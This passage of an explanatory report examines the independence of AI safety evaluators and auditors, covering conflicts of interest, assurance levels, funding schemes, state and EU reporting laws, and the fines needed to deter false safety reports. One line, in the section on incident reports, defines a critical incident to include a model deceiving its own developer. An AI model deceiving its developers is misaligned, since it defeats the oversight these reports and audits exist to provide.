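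Bak-Coleman seems to have learned of the job talks from METR's own report. METR therefore deserves credit for disclosing more than the checklist required, but a less careful evaluator could have followed the same checklist without disclosing such talks.

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under assessment but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public documents don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's influence could also bias a report toward being too harsh rather than too lenient.

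Donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a donor owns $500 million of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. The donor may never mention this, and may give because they fear AI and want honest reports. But a reader who doesn't know about the shares can't judge how likely they are to have affected the report.

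He also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. No disclosure form could fully solve this, because every embedded evaluator has the same conflict of interest. A developer could weaken its own leverage by promising several years of access in advance, regardless of what the evaluator finds. OpenAI's first agreements run for weeks or months, so the assessors will soon need new ones.

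METR has mainly answered such criticism by saying that it takes no funding from AI developers. That addresses fees, but not donors' shares, job offers or access. Bak-Coleman documents connections between people and money, but these don't show that anyone softened a finding. METR has published several results that developers would not have chosen, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack. A better test would be to have a second evaluator, with different donors and no hope of another invitation, repeat the assessment. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in several evaluators and let them disagree in public, which would make this easier.

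### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should state how much confidence readers can place in it. They define four AI Assurance Levels based on how much an auditor can see and how much it must accept without checking.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for all advanced AI developers. It matched best practice when they wrote in January 2026. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system.

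A Level 2 auditor sees more private information than a Level 1 auditor, relies less on the company's statements, and examines the company as a whole. A Level 1 auditor might test a model for hacking ability, while a Level 2 auditor would also ask whether staff used a more dangerous version internally and who decided it was safe. Under the proposal that defines these levels, the leading companies should reach Level 2 soon.

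At Level 3, the auditor would take still less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and decisions. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor would need to know, for example, that the model it tested was the one the company used, and that no second set of training records existed.

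OpenAI's November agreements go beyond Level 1 in some ways, since assessors can study unreleased models and training data. But each assessor sees only a selected part of the company, and Apollo must often rely on OpenAI to confirm what employees say. This falls well short of Level 2, where assessors see the whole organisation. Stating the level in each report would help readers avoid mistaking a careful study of one training run for a judgement on the company.

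A level describes access and trust but not the auditor's motives, so Brundage and colleagues add safeguards for independence. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. They also propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper. Its proposals would create much more work for such organisations, though the new body would also supervise them.

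### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. The main alternatives to payment by those companies are payment by insurers, levies on the industry and pools run by a regulator.

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely one is. If the insurer chose and paid the auditor, a flattering report would cost it money. This arrangement works best for ordinary harms, such as leaked customer data. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst cases. It may also refuse to cover them.

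Under a levy, every developer pays into a fund regardless of what auditors find. A levy of 0.1% on the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026 would raise almost $17 million a quarter from Anthropic alone. Over a year, that is nearly as much as METR raised in its six months of fundraising. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, developers would contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the first money. No single developer could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. But if developers also ran the fund, they could agree to favour lenient auditors, since all of them would benefit.

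A regulator could run the pool instead and assign the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft a bill under which the government would license evaluators, so he was also arguing for his own organisation's plan.

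Very few organisations can examine how an advanced AI model was trained, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could sample emissions from a chimney. Many of the staff at these few organisations have worked for an AI developer or may want to. A regulator that excluded everyone with a recent tie to a developer might have nobody left to assign to a difficult case, so it would probably have to train new auditors as well as pay them.

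A pool also wouldn't guarantee assessors access. Gujarat's factories were legally required to undergo an audit, but OpenAI can decide what its four assessors see, even if somebody else pays them.

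## Do current rules make accurate AI safety reports worth the developer's while?

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors are voluntary, but California and the European Union already require the largest AI developers to report on the dangers of their models. Laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. Developers must report much the same things under all four, but the maximum fines differ enormously.

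### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that describes their safety thresholds and what they do when a model reaches one. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risks, the results and the part that outside evaluators played, which they can do in a system card. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

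SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about whether the company follows its own framework. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for a false statement or a missing report, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before the bill passed.

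The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duties and the same exception, but its fines rise to $3 million for later violations. New York lowered the act's fines before it took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Large developers will pay the running costs of the state office that administers the act.

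The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) made Illinois the third state to use this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely on developers' own accounts of their compliance.

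The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model in Europe. The Commission can fine developers for breaking the act's rules or for giving misleading information in response to its requests.

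| Law | Who checks | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office, which can test a model itself | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No routine audit | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No routine audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
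| Illinois SB 315 | Outside auditor every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Two more California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, focus more on the organisations that check AI systems than on developers' own reports. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

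Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced systems to a government evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. If the federal government adopts rules on reporting incidents, California and New York can let developers follow those instead of the state rules. Illinois can do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

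### A fine of $1 million and a fine of 3%

Consider a hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of $40 billion. Its tests suggest that a new model has crossed a safety threshold, but it could gain $500 million by reporting that the model hasn't and releasing it a few months earlier. Under the condition for overstating, the false report is unprofitable only if the chance of discovery, q, exceeds b/(b + f).

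If the fine were $1 million, which is about 13 minutes of this developer's turnover, q would have to exceed 500/501, or 99.8%. If the fine were 3% of annual turnover, or $1.2 billion, q would have to exceed 500/1,700, or about 29%.

Even this calculation overstates how much the fines deter lying, because the formula assumes that a liar loses the gain when caught. While the clinic charity would have to return the money it received for children it invented, a developer that released a model early would have won its customers long before anyone exposed the report, and none of these laws expressly requires it to give the earnings back. If it keeps the whole $500 million, lying is profitable unless qf exceeds $500 million.

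| Fine | Chance of discovery needed if the developer loses the gain | Chance needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.8% | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million | 99.4% | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million | 98.0% | No chance is high enough |
| $1.2 billion | 29.4% | 41.7% |

The third row shows the maximum fine that California's lawmakers rejected, which would have made almost no difference to a developer of this size. The developer would pay the same amount if a court found ten separate violations in one system card and fined it $1 million for each.

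The European fine might not deter the developer either. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion to deter misreporting, which is nearly four times the maximum. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum. If it chose $400 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 56%. With that fine, a developer that kept its gain would come out ahead even if discovery were certain.

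A $1 million fine can still deter lies that gain a company little. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the fine outweighs any gain below $250,000. It may therefore be enough to make a company publish a report on time or correct a minor claim, but it can't outweigh the value of an early launch.

### Customers and courts

A developer caught lying about a safety test may lose customers as well as pay a fine. If the invented company lost customers worth 5% of a year's turnover, f would rise by $2 billion, and this loss would provide almost all the deterrence under the $1 million fine. The chance of discovery needed to deter the company would fall from 99.8% to 20%, or to 25% if it kept the original gain after being caught.

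Nobody knows how many customers a developer would lose if it were caught filing a false report. In one run of the simulated AI market that Dave and colleagues built, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a month. But the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated customers reacted, and those customers were reacting to an incident, not to a false report. Real customers might stay if they thought other developers' reports were no more reliable.

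Lawsuits could add to the cost. All three state laws leave existing legal duties and remedies in place, so people harmed by a model and shareholders misled by a company can still sue under other laws. New York and Illinois give them no new right to sue over a breach of the reporting rules. But if the Attorney General proved in court that a developer had lied about its tests, the evidence would probably help other people suing the developer. A case that led to only a small fine could then cost the developer far more than $1 million.

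### How a false report might come out

All these costs depend on somebody discovering the lie, and employees are the most likely to know about it. Suppose 30 people have seen the true result, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance rises to 45%. In the example, that would be high enough for the maximum European fine to deter lying, but far too low for the state fines to do so. Real colleagues don't decide independently, however, and may all stay silent because they are afraid of the same manager.

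California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Judges can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and must consider whether the retaliation would scare other employees out of reporting.

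SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only certain employees, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Outside evaluators aren't on the list of people an employee can report to, although contact with METR was at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October. Other California laws may protect some of the people SB 53 leaves out. Illinois has similar rules, but without California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

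Large developers in California and Illinois must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. Directors and officers see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. A director who has seen such a report can't easily claim later that the company's public statements were an honest mistake.

Incident reports can also reveal a false safety claim, because an accident may contradict a reassuring test. A 72-hour deadline gives developers less time to prepare a favourable account than California's 15 days. But the states define a critical safety incident narrowly, as one that involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers doesn't automatically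 qualify. The reports are also exempt from public records laws. The states' published yearly summaries will leave out developers' names, so customers can't compare an incident with the system card, although officials can.

### Repeating the tests

Auditors in Illinois will be able to see much more than the public. The developer must give them all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of its published reports, but it can restrict note-taking or make them read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods, the auditors' conflicts of interest and any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

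In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Gujarat's reform combined a flat fee with random assignment of auditors and back-checks, while Illinois requires only the flat fee. Illinois auditors also don't have to repeat any safety tests. They could confirm that a developer followed its own procedures and published a summary on time without learning whether the model would have scored higher with better elicitation.

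Europe's AI Office can repeat a developer's tests, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. How much this raises the chance of discovering a misreported result will depend on how often the Office uses the power and whether it can match the developer's skill at elicitation.

A regulator that repeats a test with secret questions also needs to know that the secret questions measure the same thing as the public ones. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, keeping questions secret made scores a worse guide to user satisfaction on three of 13 tests, including one on clinical reasoning. The public version of that test mainly measured knowledge, but the secret version put more weight on general reasoning, at which the simulated developers were stronger, so their scores rose although users were no more satisfied with the models.

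When the private versions gave each skill the same weight as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared, so secrecy had not caused it. An AI regulator whose secret questions are poorly matched to the public ones could accuse an honest developer or clear a dishonest one. Dave and colleagues chose the weights by hand. When they used a different set of starting tests, the problem with the clinical test disappeared in the runs where simple rules made the decisions. They did not simulate fines or audits of safety claims, but they propose that later simulations cover disclosure laws such as SB 53 and audits of voluntary safety promises.

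### Paying auditors to be vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a government scheme that pays auditors for each unsafe developer they catch can fail. Auditors in the model choose whether to spend money on good methods. A good auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The government can't tell good auditors from poor ones, but developers can, and many learn to behave safely only when they face a good one.

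In the model, a good auditor loses 1 unit on each company before any government payment, while a poor auditor breaks even. The government offers 1.2 units per company. The table shows what each auditor earns when companies adapt this way.

| Government payment | Good auditor, companies behave safely | Poor auditor, companies behave unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| The same for every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
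| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Paid to every auditor, but withdrawn after a missed failure | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty doesn't work because a good auditor deters companies from unsafe behaviour and then has nothing to catch. Auditors stop investing in good audits, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. add that bounties could tempt auditors to exaggerate dangers, which would be misreporting in the other direction. If the government instead pays auditors but withdraws the payment when they miss a failure, good auditing becomes the better choice. In the full simulation, where auditors and companies copy whoever is doing best, some auditors still return to poor work, so this payment reduces unsafe behaviour without ending it.

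The result depends heavily on the government finding every failure that an auditor missed. If it found only a share m of them, a poor auditor would keep 1.2(1 − m) units on average, and the government would have to offer more than 1/m units to make good auditing more profitable than poor auditing. If it found only one missed failure in ten, it would have to offer more than 10 units instead of just over 1. A government that can find most missed failures already knows much of what it wanted to learn from the auditors, and Bova et al. accept that the government would have to monitor the industry closely itself.

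Bova et al. also assume that companies can judge an auditor's quality before deciding how to behave. If they couldn't, they would be unable to take less care when the auditor was poor, and a bounty might work better. The model has 50 AI companies, and payments to auditors helped less when the researchers reduced this to about ten. Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so the results with fewer companies may be more relevant. Companies in the model choose only how safely to develop AI, not what to write in a report.

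Paying auditors more made results worse where the danger was low and caution slowed progress a great deal, because they held back companies that society would have preferred to let go faster. Direct regulation by a government equally good at detection deterred more unsafe behaviour but also caused more of this unnecessary delay.

Illinois's auditors will receive a fee that can't depend on their findings, like the second payment in the table. The act's penalties fall on developers, so it contains no fine for an auditor who misses a false statement. In the model, such a fee gives auditors no reason to do good work. Real auditors may care about their reputation or refuse to do bad work, but Illinois could add a stronger reason by taking back fees, or barring an auditor from further work, after a serious failure that the auditor should have found. The supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues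 propose could bar such auditors.

### Could penalties discourage testing?

A developer that publishes many detailed results gives a prosecutor more statements to challenge than one that runs fewer tests or describes them vaguely. Stronger penalties for false statements could therefore leave the public with less information.

If fines apply even to honest mistakes, a fine large enough to deter lying is also large enough to discourage honest developers from publishing detailed results. Suppose an honest developer plans to publish 20 test results, each with a 1% chance of turning out to be seriously misleading. There is an 18% chance that at least one will. With a $1.2 billion fine, publishing the results would cost the developer an average of almost $220 million, so publishing a single vague paragraph would be much safer. With a $1 million fine, the average cost would be only about $180,000,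 too little to change the developer's decision.

The state laws encourage accurate reporting mainly through their good-faith exception. A developer that tested carefully and explained its methods has little to fear from a result that later proves wrong. The laws also discourage silence by penalizing missing reports. Developers can redact trade secrets or dangerous details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can check whether the redactions hid a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith, but they would limit it to auditors who follow established practices so that it doesn't excuse carelessness.

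These answers do more to protect accurate details than to encourage developers to provide them. Each developer writes its own framework and, in the three states, can be fined for breaking it. A company that promised monthly tests could be fined for skipping one, while a company that promised only "appropriate" testing would be much harder to fault. A developer that weakens its framework in a way that matters must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that developers have often left such changes unclear, which the new rule should make harder.

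The states don't fine a developer for having a dangerous model, so it has little to lose by honestly reporting a bad result unless its own framework then requires a pause, as Anthropic's used to. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require audits when they buy AI, especially for health care and defence, which would also give developers a financial reason to report thoroughly and accurately.

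The good-faith exception also leaves open how courts will treat a developer that avoided a test because it feared the result. The developer's statement that it "found no evidence" of danger might be literally true, but a court could still find the statement misleading or decide that relying on so little testing was unreasonable. The Attorney General would first have to learn why nobody ran the test, and would probably need an employee to explain.
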